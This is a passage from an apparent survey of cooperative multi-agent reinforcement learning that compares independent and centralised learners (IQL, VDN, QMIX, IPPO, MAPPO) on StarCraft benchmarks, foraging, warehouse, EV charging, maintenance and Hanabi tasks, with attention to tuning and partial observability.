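On three of the easier maps, IQL did worse than the script. On 1c3s5z, it won 21% of games, while the script won 81%. But it had the highest score of all on bane_vs_bane, a battle between two large armies, where it easily found a winning strategy while the other learners' results varied widely between runs. Having many agents is therefore not enough to make independent learning fail, even though it raises the chance that at least one of them is exploring on a given step. With 24 agents and the final exploration rate of 5%, at least one was exploring on 71% of training steps.

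Rashid and colleagues also tested whether memory mattered by training QMIX with and without the recurrent layer on two maps. The version without memory did just as well on 3s5z, but memory was crucial on 3s_vs_5z, where three Stalkers have to "kite" five Zealots, retreating out of reach and turning to shoot whenever they can. Memory likely helps there because an agent's observations don't include the time until its weapon can fire again, which only the full state contains, so a Stalker has to remember when it last fired. The marines in the 2017 replay experiments did receive that information.

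They also tested the mixing network, whose nonlinearity had let QMIX solve the two-step game. In the StarCraft battles, the trained network was close to a weighted sum on almost every step. Replacing it with a single linear layer made QMIX worse on two of three maps, but using two linear layers in a row recovered most of the loss. The second linear layer doesn't let the network represent anything new and only makes the weights easier to train. Most of the original network's advantage over a single linear layer on these maps therefore had little to do with the richer team values that QMIX was designed to represent.

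### Independent policy learners catch up

From 2018 to 2020, results like these supported ranking QMIX first, VDN second and independent learners far behind. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) challenged this ranking with independent PPO (IPPO).

PPO learns a policy, which gives each action a probability, and a separate value estimate that it uses only in training. After playing for a while, it calculates an advantage A for each action taken, which measures how much better the outcome was than the value estimate predicted. It then adjusts the policy to increase

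min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) A )

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose an action had probability 0.5. If it turned out well, PPO has a reason to raise its probability to 0.6 but no reason to go further. If it turned out badly, the reason to lower it disappears at 0.4. PPO then discards the data and plays again with the new policy.

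In IPPO, both the policy and the value estimate use only the agent's own observations. Agents share weights, as in the SMAC version of IQL. On most maps, the agents received their last four observations instead of using a recurrent network. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) differs from IPPO mainly in that its value estimate also uses the full state, which makes it a CTDE method.

IPPO beat QMIX on corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, three of the hardest maps. After 10 million steps it won 80% of games on corridor and 60% on 6h_vs_8z, compared with 0% and 9% in earlier published results for MAPPO. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave their agents' value functions the full state, performance became substantially worse on several hard maps, possibly because the full state contains a lot of information irrelevant to any one agent.

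Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, read the 2020 results less favourably and judged IPPO worse than QMIX overall. They then ran a larger comparison on 23 maps, with six runs each and similar tuning effort for every method they trained. These are some of their median win rates:

| Map | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 100 | 100 | 95.3 |
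| 5m_vs_6m | 87.5 | 89.1 | 75.8 |
| MMM2 | 86.7 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 82.8 | 84.4 | 82.8 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 69.5 | 93.8 | 39.1 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
| corridor | 98.4 | 100 | 84.4 |

IPPO and MAPPO had nearly equal medians on almost every map, with 27m_vs_30m as the main exception, so access to the full state made little difference to PPO. But the runs behind some medians varied widely, and IPPO's standard deviation on 6h_vs_8z was 33 points.

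MAPPO's score on the corridor map had meanwhile risen from 0% in the earlier publication to 100%, although the map and the algorithm's name had not changed.

### How much of a score is tuning

QMIX's scores vary just as much. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, changed only QMIX's settings and tuned them separately for each map. *MAGIC* (2026) proposes a newer method and includes QMIX as a baseline. The next table compares QMIX's win rates from these and the earlier studies.

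| Map | Rashid and colleagues | Hu and colleagues, before tuning | Hu and colleagues, after tuning | Yu and colleagues | *MAGIC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 70 | 84 | 90 | 75.8 | 78.5 |
| MMM2 | 69 | 98 | 100 | 87.5 | 74.2 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 49 | 56 | 100 | 39.1 | not tested |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2 | 3 | 93 | 82.8 | not tested |
| 6h_vs_8z | 3 | 0 | 93 | 9.4 | 58.6 |
| corridor | 1 | 0 | 100 | 84.4 | 48.2 |

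The studies summarise their runs in slightly different ways and don't all train for the same length of time, but that can hardly explain why QMIX's results on corridor range from 0 to 100%. A new method that scores 80% there would seem much better than QMIX if compared with one of these results, but worse if compared with another.

The 2021 tuning study by Hu and colleagues identified several settings that mattered:

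- Replacing one standard rule for adjusting network weights (RMSProp) with another (Adam), while collecting games in parallel, raised the win rate on corridor by 100 points.
- Lowering the exploration rate over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 added 38 points on 6h_vs_8z. Stretching this to a million steps made learning collapse.
- Widening the networks from 64 to 256 units added 18 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.
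- A replay memory of 5,000 episodes gave steadier learning than one of 20,000, partly, they think, because samples go out of date faster in teams.

As in the penalty game, the exploration schedule alone could decide between failure and success.

When Hu and colleagues gave other methods the same treatment, the gaps between methods became much smaller. On the eight harder maps that appear in both their comparison and the original one, QMIX's average lead over VDN shrank from 19 points to 4, and nearly all of the remaining lead came from one map, 3s5z_vs_3s6z. QPLEX and weighted QMIX, which can represent more team values than QMIX, did no better than QMIX on average.

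That study did not include IQL. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports results for IQL, VDN and QMIX with better network sizes and 8 million training steps on the five hardest maps. All three did better than in the original SMAC paper. The 2023 paper also reports that independent learners improve when they learn the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. IQL's zeros in the original table are therefore partly due to settings and training time, although nobody in these studies tuned IQL as thoroughly as QMIX.

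### What independent PPO proves about independent Q-learning

In both IPPO and IQL, each agent receives its own observations and the team reward. IPPO wins most of the battles, so this information must be enough to win them. One could conclude that independent learning was not the cause of IQL's poor results, and that the case for centralised training on these maps was always weak.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IQL performed worse than IPPO and was generally less stable across a wide range of maps. If both learners have enough information and only IPPO succeeds, IQL's failure must come from how it learns.

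PPO changes an agent's behaviour gradually, which gives its partners time to adapt. For example, an independent Q-learner with two actions and an exploration rate of 5% plays its lower-valued action 2.5% of the time. If a small update raises that action's value just above the other's, the agent suddenly plays it 97.5% of the time, and every partner faces a teammate that behaves very differently. If a PPO agent played the action 2.5% of the time, clipping would remove the incentive to raise that above 3% in one round of training.

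The experiments support this explanation. Without clipping, the independent policy learner did poorly on all six maps tested, and lowering its learning rate did not compensate for the lack of clipping. That version also trained on fresh data, so avoiding an outdated replay memory can't be the whole reason for IPPO's success.

IPPO's success also depends on the kind of coordination SMAC requires. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that overgeneralisation doesn't seem to occur on these maps, though IPPO did suffer from it in a separate hunting game with a penalty for failed coordination. They suggest that a battle breaks up a difficult simultaneous choice into a sequence of easier ones. For example, if one marine fires at an enemy, the others can see this and join in on the next step.

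The default reward makes this easier still, because a unit that fires alone earns some reward for the damage it does, whereas an agent that plays *a* alone in the climbing game can bring the team a penalty of 30. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) shows how much IPPO relies on frequent rewards. With sparse rewards, IPPO won no games on 3m (three marines against three), 2s3z or 6h_vs_8z. With the default reward, Yu and colleagues had measured win rates of 100%, 100% and 84% on these maps.

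IPPO's results therefore show that an independent learner can do well when its partners change slowly and useful actions are rewarded even without perfect coordination. They are not evidence that IPPO or an independent Q-learner would solve the climbing game.

### Winning without looking

SMAC also may not test partial observability. If every battle began the same way and the same actions always had the same effects, a team could win by repeating one fixed sequence of actions without observing anything, so limits on its sight wouldn't hurt it.

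Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested how close the old maps come to this. They trained MAPPO and QMIX agents that received only their agent number and the current time step, and compared them with ordinary agents, which received their usual observations and the time step. The restricted agents' policies are called open-loop, because nothing that happens in the battle affects their choices, although the training procedure could still use the full state.

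On 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane, the open-loop MAPPO agents did as well as the ordinary ones. They also won often on 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, although the ordinary agents did much better there. Open-loop QMIX did well on 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2, among others. There were only four maps on which both open-loop learners failed: 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z and corridor.

In the original table, IQL won only 10% of games on 3s5z, but agents that see nothing except the clock can win there regularly. Neither limited sight nor a lack of memory can therefore have caused IQL's failure there. The more likely causes are partners whose behaviour keeps changing and a team reward that doesn't show which agent earned it. VDN's shared error helps with these problems.

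In a second test, Ellis and colleagues used a new network to predict the team values of trained QMIX teams, with every feature of the observations and the state blanked out. The network could predict these values from the time step alone with an error of 5 to 10% for most of an episode, peaking at about 15%.

Even the information SMAC hides is rarely important. Agents can see further than they can shoot, so a unit can fire at any enemy in range without help from its teammates. Enemies also start nearby and attack. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent sees something that matters to another agent's choice, and the other agent doesn't know it and can't infer it. The light switch in the prisoners' riddle meets this condition because only the visitor sees it, but most SMAC battles barely meet it.

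### What SMACv2 changes

SMACv2, the replacement that Ellis and colleagues built, makes three changes to the battles:

- The game draws each team's units at random in every episode, from three types per army.
- The units' starting positions are also random. Either the two teams mirror each other across the map, or the enemies surround the agents on four sides.
- Sight and attack ranges follow each unit's real values in *StarCraft II* in place of the fixed nine and six, with a minimum attack range of two.

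In SMACv2, an agent's unit type and starting position are no longer predictable before the battle. The benchmark's 15 scenarios cover five team sizes for each of the game's three armies (Protoss, Terran and Zerg). The open-loop agents couldn't learn a good policy on any of them. Blanking out all the features also raised the error in predicting QMIX's team values more in every SMACv2 scenario tested than on any of the old maps.

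The ranking also changed. After 10 million steps and three runs per method, QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, with a clear lead in two Protoss scenarios and similar final scores in most others. QMIX also learned from fewer games. MAPPO was still improving on several of the larger maps when training stopped, so a longer run might have reversed some results. QPLEX did worse than QMIX on several maps, especially with 20 agents per side.

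IPPO and MAPPO still performed almost identically in SMACv2, where agents must respond to what they see, so PPO's value estimate apparently gains little from the full state. On the old maps, the similar results could have been because observations hardly mattered, in which case extra information in training wouldn't have mattered either.

The main SMACv2 comparison left out IQL and VDN, so it doesn't show how independent Q-learning performs on the newer scenarios. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* later tested plain VDN in nine SMACv2 scenarios, with five runs each, and found that it was not competitive. QMIX sometimes learned quickly at first but often ended below the best methods. VDN and QMIX may have nearly tied on the old maps, after tuning, because those maps were too easy to separate them. However, these baselines didn't receive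 the same map-by-map tuning in the SMACv2 test.

SMACv2 still leaves most of the relevant information in view, so Ellis and colleagues added a harder version, the extended partial observability challenge. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it normally from then on. Every other agent has only a fixed probability of ever being able to see that enemy, even at close range. In the recommended setting this probability is zero, so no other agent ever sees it. Six agents fight five enemies, and the game no longer gives agents a list of possible attacks, because the list would reveal enemies they can't see.

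QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of these battles when all agents could see every enemy in range, but struggled to reach even modest win rates when only the first agent could. Giving the others a 50% chance of seeing each enemy hardly helped. QMIX's win rate fell less than MAPPO's, perhaps because QMIX makes better use of the full state during training. To do better, agents would have to show each other where the enemies are through their movements and shots, as the prisoners did with the switch.

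### Results from 2025 and 2026

Win rates on SMACv2 are not yet close to 100%, unlike those on the old maps. In the five-against-five Protoss scenario, *MAGIC* reports final win rates of 36.8% for QMIX, 47.5% for MAPPO and 66.5% for its own method, over five runs. On the old 3s5z map, all three methods scored between 92 and 98%.

*Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) reports the opposite order in the same scenario, with QMIX winning 26% of games and MAPPO 18% after about 3 million steps. With ten Terran units against eleven, QMIX won 5% and MAPPO 1% after even less training. The short training might explain QMIX's lead, since QMIX needs fewer games to learn. But in the *MAGIC* experiments, MAPPO also had the higher average win rate over all of training, 22.3% to 15.4%, so training time is probably not the full explanation. Differences in implementation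 could easily produce a gap of this size.

Two other studies report clear gains on SMACv2. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that IPPO and MAPPO were still competitive on most of the old maps it tested, but its own method, which works out each agent's contribution at several levels, did significantly better on SMACv2. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps track of joint actions that are currently second-best, in case they later become the best. It beat its baselines in every SMACv2 scenario it tested, with the largest lead in two of the five-against-five scenarios. These studies all compare a new method of their own with older ones, and given the history of QMIX on corridor, their results need confirmation from someone who tunes the baselines just as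 hard.

Newer benchmarks address other weaknesses, especially the built-in opponent, which follows fixed rules, so a team may win by exploiting a quirk in them. According to *HLSMAC* (2025), the SMAC-Hard benchmark lets researchers edit the opponent's strategy and chooses among several opponents at random. HLSMAC itself tests higher-level strategy instead of the control of individual units. In *StarCraft+*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the script with learning algorithms that fight each other, either in pairs or against a mixture of opponents. This resembles the swapping of partners in laser tag, except that the opponents change instead of the teammates.

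### Do trained agents use their memory?

An agent may need to respond to its surroundings without needing to remember anything, but agents in SMACv2 do need memory. Tessera and colleagues found that memory helped in five-unit battles in a fast reimplementation of SMACv2.

They also measured how much the agents' actions depended on what they saw and on their hidden state. The measure, mutual information, is

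I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

The measure is zero if X gives no information about Y. With ten possible actions, its maximum is ln 10, or about 2.30. The agents reached about 22% of this maximum for observations and 33% for the hidden state. Tessera and colleagues conclude that SMACv2 is a significant improvement but could require agents to use history much more.

The percentages probably make the dependence look weaker than it is. An agent can reach the maximum only if it uses all ten actions equally often. If an agent attacks in half of all situations and moves left in the other half, the measure reaches only ln 2, or 30% of the maximum, even when the agent's observation fully determines its action. The direct comparison between recurrent and memoryless agents is therefore better evidence, and it shows that memory matters in these battles.

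This does not hold for cooperative benchmarks in general. Abel and Storkey (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined a wider set of popular tasks and found that agents without memory matched those with memory in more than half of the scenarios. Agents often coordinated by synchronising their actions, which is brittle, and less often by influencing what another agent did later.

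A benchmark score alone can't show that a recurrent learner has solved the problem of hidden information. A researcher can easily check this by training the same learner without memory, and again with only the time step as input, before attributing a win to its recurrent network. For the StarCraft battles, most such checks have used policy learners or QMIX, not independent Q-learners.

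## Foraging, warehouse and engineering tasks: where independent learners keep up

Outside StarCraft, QMIX's lead over independent Q-learning (IQL) is much less consistent. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, by Georgios Papoudakis and colleagues, compares nine algorithms on 25 tasks, six of which are versions of the climbing and penalty games. On the other 19, QMIX had the higher average return on ten, IQL on eight, and they tied on one.

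The table gives some of the returns outside StarCraft. Higher is better, but the scales differ from row to row.

| Task | IQL | VDN | QMIX | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 8 × 8 grid, two agents, both needed for every item | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Foraging, 10 × 10 grid, three agents | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15 grid, four agents, three items | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
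| Particles: speaker and listener | −18.4 | −16.0 | −11.6 | −13.1 |
| Particles: spread | −132.6 | −131.0 | −126.6 | −133.9 |
| Particles: tag | 22.2 | 24.5 | 31.2 | 19.4 |
| Smallest warehouse, four robots | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 31.8 |

Each number is the highest five-run average reached at any test during training. The agents again shared weights. IPPO, which cannot reuse old experience, trained on ten times as many steps as the three Q-learners.

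### Foraging, and what it means to need a partner

In level-based foraging, agents walk around a grid and collect food. Each agent and food item has a level. Agents next to an item can collect it if the levels of those who try add up to at least the item's level. A return of 1 means the team collected all the food.

Papoudakis and colleagues attribute IQL's good results on the smaller grids to how much each agent can achieve alone. Walking to the nearest food and trying to load it is a decent policy whatever the others do. Loading a heavy item together is harder to learn, because the agents first have to find the right joint action by chance.

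Suppose an agent can collect a small item alone for a reward of 0.2, or a large one for 0.6 with its partner's help. If the partner helps with probability p, trying for the large item has an expected reward of 0.6p, which is more than 0.2 only if p is above a third. A partner that moves at random will help much less often than that, so the agent learns to prefer the small item. This is a mild version of the climbing game, with the small item as the safe action.

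But IQL scored a perfect 1.00 on the 8 × 8 grid, where every item needs both agents. By the same calculation, trying to load is better than doing nothing however rarely the partner helps, because the agents have no small item to collect instead and a failed attempt only wastes time. IQL can therefore learn tasks that need a partner, but it struggles when agents have a safer alternative or are penalised for trying alone. In the penalty game with k at −25 or below, all nine algorithms settled on the safe joint action worth 2, including those with a centralised value estimate.

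IQL did badly on the 15 × 15 grids, with returns of 0.17 and 0.22 in the two tasks not shown above. Independence can't be the reason, because VDN and QMIX also did badly there and independent policy learners did well. Papoudakis and colleagues blame outdated samples in IQL's replay memory. That may be part of the reason, but IPPO also had ten times as much experience, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

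### Particle tasks and the value of memory

In the particle tasks, agents move freely on a plane. In spread, they have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In tag, they chase a prey that follows a policy trained beforehand. In the third task, a speaker knows which landmark is the target but can't move, and a listener can move but doesn't know the target.

QMIX did better than IQL on all of them, most clearly in tag and the speaker–listener task. Papoudakis and colleagues mention a poor solution to the speaker–listener task with a return of about −17, in which the listener presumably ignores the speaker and heads for a point between the landmarks. IQL averaged −18.4, so many of its teams probably did no better than that.

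Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, tested whether memory helps on a related task in which each of two agents must reach a landmark that only the other one knows. Adding recurrence to an independent DQN raised its performance from well below that of the methods with centralised training to about their level. MAPPO, which uses a centralised value estimate, did equally well with and without recurrence.

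In a cooperative version of the Atari game Space Invaders, the result was the opposite: plain DQN beat recurrent DQN, and plain MAPPO beat recurrent MAPPO. The agents received the full contents of the game console's memory, so they had little to gain from remembering. QMIX and COMA scored poorly in this game, but both had recurrent networks, and Lee and colleagues think this is the likely reason. Anyone who compared only QMIX with plain DQN could have mistaken a cost of recurrence for a cost of centralised training. (All the methods ran on default settings, which is another reason for caution.)

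Lee and colleagues also replaced each player's own reward with the sum of both players' rewards. This did not hurt independent DQN, although it introduces the spurious rewards that VDN is meant to remove. The likely reason is that the partner shoots aliens at much the same rate whatever the agent does, so the extra reward raises the values of all the agent's actions about equally and leaves their order unchanged. The extra reward also adds noise, but more data can average it out.

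### Why every Q-learner failed in the warehouse

In the robot warehouse, robots fetch requested shelves, carry them to a workstation and later return them. Each robot sees only the 3 × 3 square around itself. It can move forward, turn, and load or unload a shelf. The team receives a reward only when a robot completes a delivery.

IQL, VDN and QMIX averaged less than one delivery per episode in every version of the task, while MAPPO reached 49 with four robots in the smallest warehouse. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that value decomposition needs frequent rewards, because there is nothing to divide among the agents when nearly every return is zero. They also suspect that networks covering all the agents' observations and actions need more feedback than this task provides. But IQL did no better, even though it has no team value to divide and no joint network.

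A shortage of training steps does not fully explain the results either, since COMA trained for as long as IPPO and made only about one delivery. Like the three Q-learners, COMA learns a value for each action. The methods that succeeded learn one value for the whole situation and adjust a policy separately.

Two features of Q-learning probably make such a task harder. First, its exploration can be poor. Before any delivery, the action values differ only by chance, yet an epsilon-greedy robot almost always takes the highest-valued action once exploration has faded. If that action is "turn left", the robot mostly spins on the spot. An untrained policy learner, by contrast, chooses more or less at random until it has some evidence. Second, one-step Q-learning spreads reward information slowly. A delivery first raises the value of the last step, then of the step before it, and so on. With a target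 network that changes only at intervals, a 30-step delivery may need up to 30 updates of that network before the first step's value reflects the reward, although generalisation between similar situations can shorten this.

The warehouse results are therefore little use for comparing independent and centralised Q-learning, since both failed. The policy learners are more informative. In the smallest warehouse, MAPPO made 5% more deliveries than IPPO with two robots and 55% more with four. Papoudakis and colleagues point out that four robots often block each other in the narrow aisles, while two rarely do.

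### Measuring how the agents coordinate

A team's return can hide many coordination failures, so Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) count them directly in *Coordination Matters*. In their main test, agents choose tasks scattered over a map, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same task at once, the nearest one gets it and the rest must idle for that step. All the agents see the whole map, so limited sight can't cause these conflicts.

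With five agents and 100 tasks on the largest map, IQL's return was 0.3% higher than that of MAA2C, a policy learner with a centralised value estimate. But IQL's agents lost their turn to a conflict nine times as often, at 0.154 agents per decision against 0.017. These conflicts barely affect the return because each one takes one step, whereas a trip across the map takes many. On a small map with three agents and six tasks, IQL's agents idled about four times as often as QMIX's, and its return was 2% lower.

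Cardei and colleagues then trained agents with an explicit penalty for losing a conflict. The conflict rate fell by 12% for QMIX but by only 4% for IQL, and returns excluding the penalty changed by less than 0.4%. IQL's weak response makes sense if the problem is choosing between equally good divisions of labour, because an agent that has learned that conflicts are bad still doesn't know which task its partner will choose.

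They also returned to foraging, with the following results:

| Foraging task | IQL return | QMIX return | MAPPO return | IQL failed loads | QMIX failed loads | MAPPO failed loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, full sight | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 19% | 39% | 53% |
| Two agents, limited sight | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 24% | 33% | 51% |
| Three agents, full sight | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 58% | 21% | 56% |
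| Three agents, limited sight | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 52% | 27% | 62% |

With two agents, who must load every item together, IQL matched MAPPO's return with far fewer failed loads, but with three agents it fell far behind. QMIX's failed-load rate looks good in the three-agent tasks only because its teams collected very little, averaging 0.16 of three items with full sight. A low count of mistakes may just mean that the agents rarely tried to load anything, so these measures need to be read alongside the return.

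The table's results also differ from those of the earlier benchmark. On the three-agent task with full sight, Papoudakis and colleagues measured 0.93 for IQL and 0.84 for QMIX, while the table shows 0.30 and 0.03. They had tuned every method on a foraging task and reported its best test result during training, which probably explains part of the difference. In the warehouse, the ranking changed too. With four robots in the smallest version, Cardei and colleagues measured 18.5 deliveries for IPPO and 4.7 for MAPPO, with very wide margins of error and no tuning for the task. MAPPO's 55% lead in the earlier study therefore depends on how carefully researchers set it up.

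### Testing for failures before they happen

Agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same return from the same situation. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this to choose which starting positions to test. They add up the differences between the agents' highest values,

D(s) = Σ | max Qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ) − max Qⱼ(oⱼ, aⱼ) |

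over all pairs of agents, and run an episode only if D is unusually large. A failure is an episode whose return would fall in the worst 5% under random testing. For separately trained agents in the speaker–listener task, 11% of the selected episodes failed. In some other tasks the selection made no difference, and in one it found fewer failures than random testing.

A large gap between two agents' expected returns doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong. If one agent can see a target and the other sees an empty corridor, they should expect different returns. Agents can also both be wrong when they agree. In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, between 63% and 85% of failures happened without a large gap at any point in the episode.

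In the speaker–listener task, the listener finished nearest a wrong landmark in about 66% of all episodes, calculated from the rates that Gross and colleagues report. The standard version of the task has three landmarks, so a listener that ignored the speaker would be wrong 67% of the time. These teams had apparently not learned to communicate at all, and their "failures" may mostly have been episodes in which the target happened to be far away.

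Gross and colleagues call training "centralised" when all the agents share one Q-network, and "decentralised" when each has its own. Others would dispute the first label, because this is ordinary parameter sharing, which Papoudakis and colleagues still count as IQL. The "decentralised" teams had the higher average return in six of the eight task versions. Because of the label, a reader could take this as a defeat for methods like QMIX, which the experiment did not include. The two kinds of team also trained with different software, one for 100 million steps and the other for 100,000.

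### Charging electric vehicles

Applied studies often report larger gaps. Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated six charging stations on a city road network. Each station observes only its own queue and load and a few facts about the vehicle, and decides whether to accept it. The reward is +1 for a successful charge, −0.1 for a rejection and −0.8 for accepting a vehicle and then failing to serve it, with smaller penalties for long queues, long distances and crowded stations.

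Over five random seeds, QMIX accepted 94.0% of requests and IQL accepted 72.4%. QMIX was ahead on every seed. The rank test that Moumni and colleagues used gives p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five pairs, because all five differences would favour the same method with probability 2/32 even if neither method were better.

The difference is probably real, but its cause is much less certain. IQL stored its values in a table with 1,152 states per station, while QMIX used neural networks with shared weights. Unlike a table, the networks can apply what they learn in one state to similar ones. The percentages also cover all 200 training episodes, not only the finished policies, so a method that learns faster scores higher even if both end up equally good. QMIX had nearly levelled off after 25 episodes.

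Moumni and colleagues tried to isolate the cause. Their IQL stations also copied some of each other's experience and received a bonus for balancing the load, but neither addition helped. In a shorter test, IQL without either addition had an average reward of 0.584, compared with 0.809 for QMIX without the bonus. This test used one seed and 50 episodes, and it still compared tabular IQL with QMIX, which uses neural networks. The obvious control would be an IQL with the same networks as QMIX.

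I would also want to see a station that accepts everybody.

 

Every vehicle that either method accepted charged successfully, so IQL was turning away many vehicles that the stations could have served. Always accepting vehicles might have performed nearly as well as QMIX without any learning, but the comparison doesn't include that rule.

### Maintaining infrastructure

In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) chose a problem small enough for them to calculate a nearly optimal centralised solution. Four components wear out, and each has its own agent, which can do nothing, inspect the component or repair it at every step. A series system needs all four components to work, while a parallel system needs only one.

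Across the decentralised methods, the best teams cost on average 0.3% more than the centralised solution in the series system and 10.3% more in the parallel one. A two-component example shows why. Suppose a repair costs 1, an unrepaired component fails with probability 0.2, a repaired one never fails, and a system failure costs 100. The expected costs are:

| System | Both repair | One repairs | Neither repairs |
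|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 2 | 21 | 36 |
| Parallel | 2 | 1 | 4 |

In the series system, each agent should repair whatever the other does. In the parallel system, an agent should repair only if the other does not, so they have to settle who does it. Against a partner that acts at random, repairing costs 1.5 on average and not repairing costs 2.5. Both agents therefore start out preferring to repair, and when both do, the cost is twice what is necessary.

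Bhustali and colleagues call the extra cost the price of decentralisation. It combines the same two kinds of loss as in the rescuers' problem. Let C* be the cost of the best centralised controller, C the cost of the trained team, and L the lowest cost that any team could reach if its agents acted only on their own information. Then

C − C* = (L − C*) + (C − L)

The first bracket is the cost of acting on local information, and the second is the cost of imperfect learning.

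Nobody calculated L here, but the results put an upper bound on it. In the parallel system, the best team whose agents acted on local information cost 6.3% more than the centralised solution. Local information therefore accounts for at most 6.3 points of the 10.3% average, and imperfect learning for at least 4. Forgetting did not contribute, because every agent received the exact probability of each possible condition of its component, calculated from its whole history.

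The performance lost by training separately is only part of the second bracket. That 6.3% team had a centralised value estimate during training, and it still may not have found the best local policy. Measuring the loss from separate training requires comparing methods that differ only in the value estimate's input, such as IPPO and MAPPO. The 10.3% average combines both kinds of method, and it includes no independent Q-learners, because the separately trained agents were all policy learners with shared weights.

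Giving agents more information while they acted did not solve the problem either. In one method, every agent saw the condition of all four components but chose its actions separately. In the parallel system, the best team trained with this method maintained only one component, whereas the centralised solution maintained two.

### What predicts the size of the gap

The number of agents and the range of their sight are poor guides on their own. These features of a task are more useful:

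- **What happens to an agent that tries alone.** If a failed attempt costs little and there is nothing safer to do, as on the 8 × 8 foraging grid, IQL can learn even tasks that always need two agents. A penalty or a tempting alternative makes the gap larger, though VDN and QMIX may fall for the same alternative.
- **Whether the best action depends on what a partner is choosing at that moment.** It does in a parallel system, and hardly at all in a series system. Where agents merely duplicate work, the cost depends on how long it takes them to recover.
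- **Whether one agent knows something that another needs.** The speaker–listener task is the clearest case here. Memory can help the receiver, but only after the agents have agreed on what the messages mean.
- **How often agents get in each other's way.** Two robots in a warehouse have little use for a centralised value estimate, and four may have more, though the two warehouse studies disagree about this.

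When rewards are rare, IQL, VDN and QMIX can all fail to begin learning a task, so the measured gap between them may be close to zero.

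## Hanabi: value learners whose partners' actions are visible

The climbing game hides only the partner's action, whereas in the card game Hanabi, players see every move but not their own cards. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which made Hanabi a benchmark for AI, points out that the players' views together cover the full state. A teammate can therefore usually see what a player needs to know, but the rules limit how teammates can share it.

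### Every move is also a message

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Two to five players work together to build one pile per colour, from 1 up to 5. Every card they add scores a point, so the maximum is 25, though some deals make that impossible.

On each turn, a player takes one of three actions. They can play a card, but the team loses one of its three lives if the card doesn't fit. They can discard a card, which regains one of the team's eight hint tokens. Or they can use a token to point out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. Most studies score a team 0 if it loses all three lives.

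A team has only eight hint tokens, so good teams use each hint to convey more than its literal content. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a team that names a card's colour only when the card is playable, so "green" also means "play this". Even leaving a hinted card unplayed can be a signal. The value of a move therefore depends partly on how teammates interpret it, as with the prisoners' light switch.

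Hanabi players take turns, so a learner doesn't have to average over a partner's simultaneous choice, as it must in the climbing game. It has already seen the partner's last move and can value its own actions differently depending on that move. But it can't see the reason for the move, because that depends on cards it can't see.

### How exploration blurs the message

Suppose a player's newest card is green, and green cards are playable 20% of the time at this point in the game. The partner can see the card, and its rule is to hint "green" if the card is playable and do something else if it isn't. If the partner never explores, the hint makes it certain that the card is playable.

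During training, however, the partner sometimes acts at random. With x for a possible situation, u for the partner's action and |U| for the number of actions available, the player's belief after seeing u is proportional to

P(x) × [ (1 − ε) × (1 if u is the partner's best action in x, otherwise 0) + ε / |U| ]

The last term is the same in every situation, so it carries no information. With ten possible actions and ε = 0.1, the partner hints "green" 91% of the time when the card is playable and 1% of the time when it isn't. The chance that a hinted card is playable is therefore 0.182 / (0.182 + 0.008) = 96%. It falls to 73% at ε = 0.5 and to 20%, the same as before the hint, at ε = 1.

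Exploration reduces the reliability of rare messages more. If only 2% of green cards were playable, the hint would be 65% reliable at ε = 0.1, because most accidental hints would point to unplayable cards. Team members have to explore to discover good signals, but exploring makes the signals less reliable while others are trying to learn them.

### The simplified action decoder

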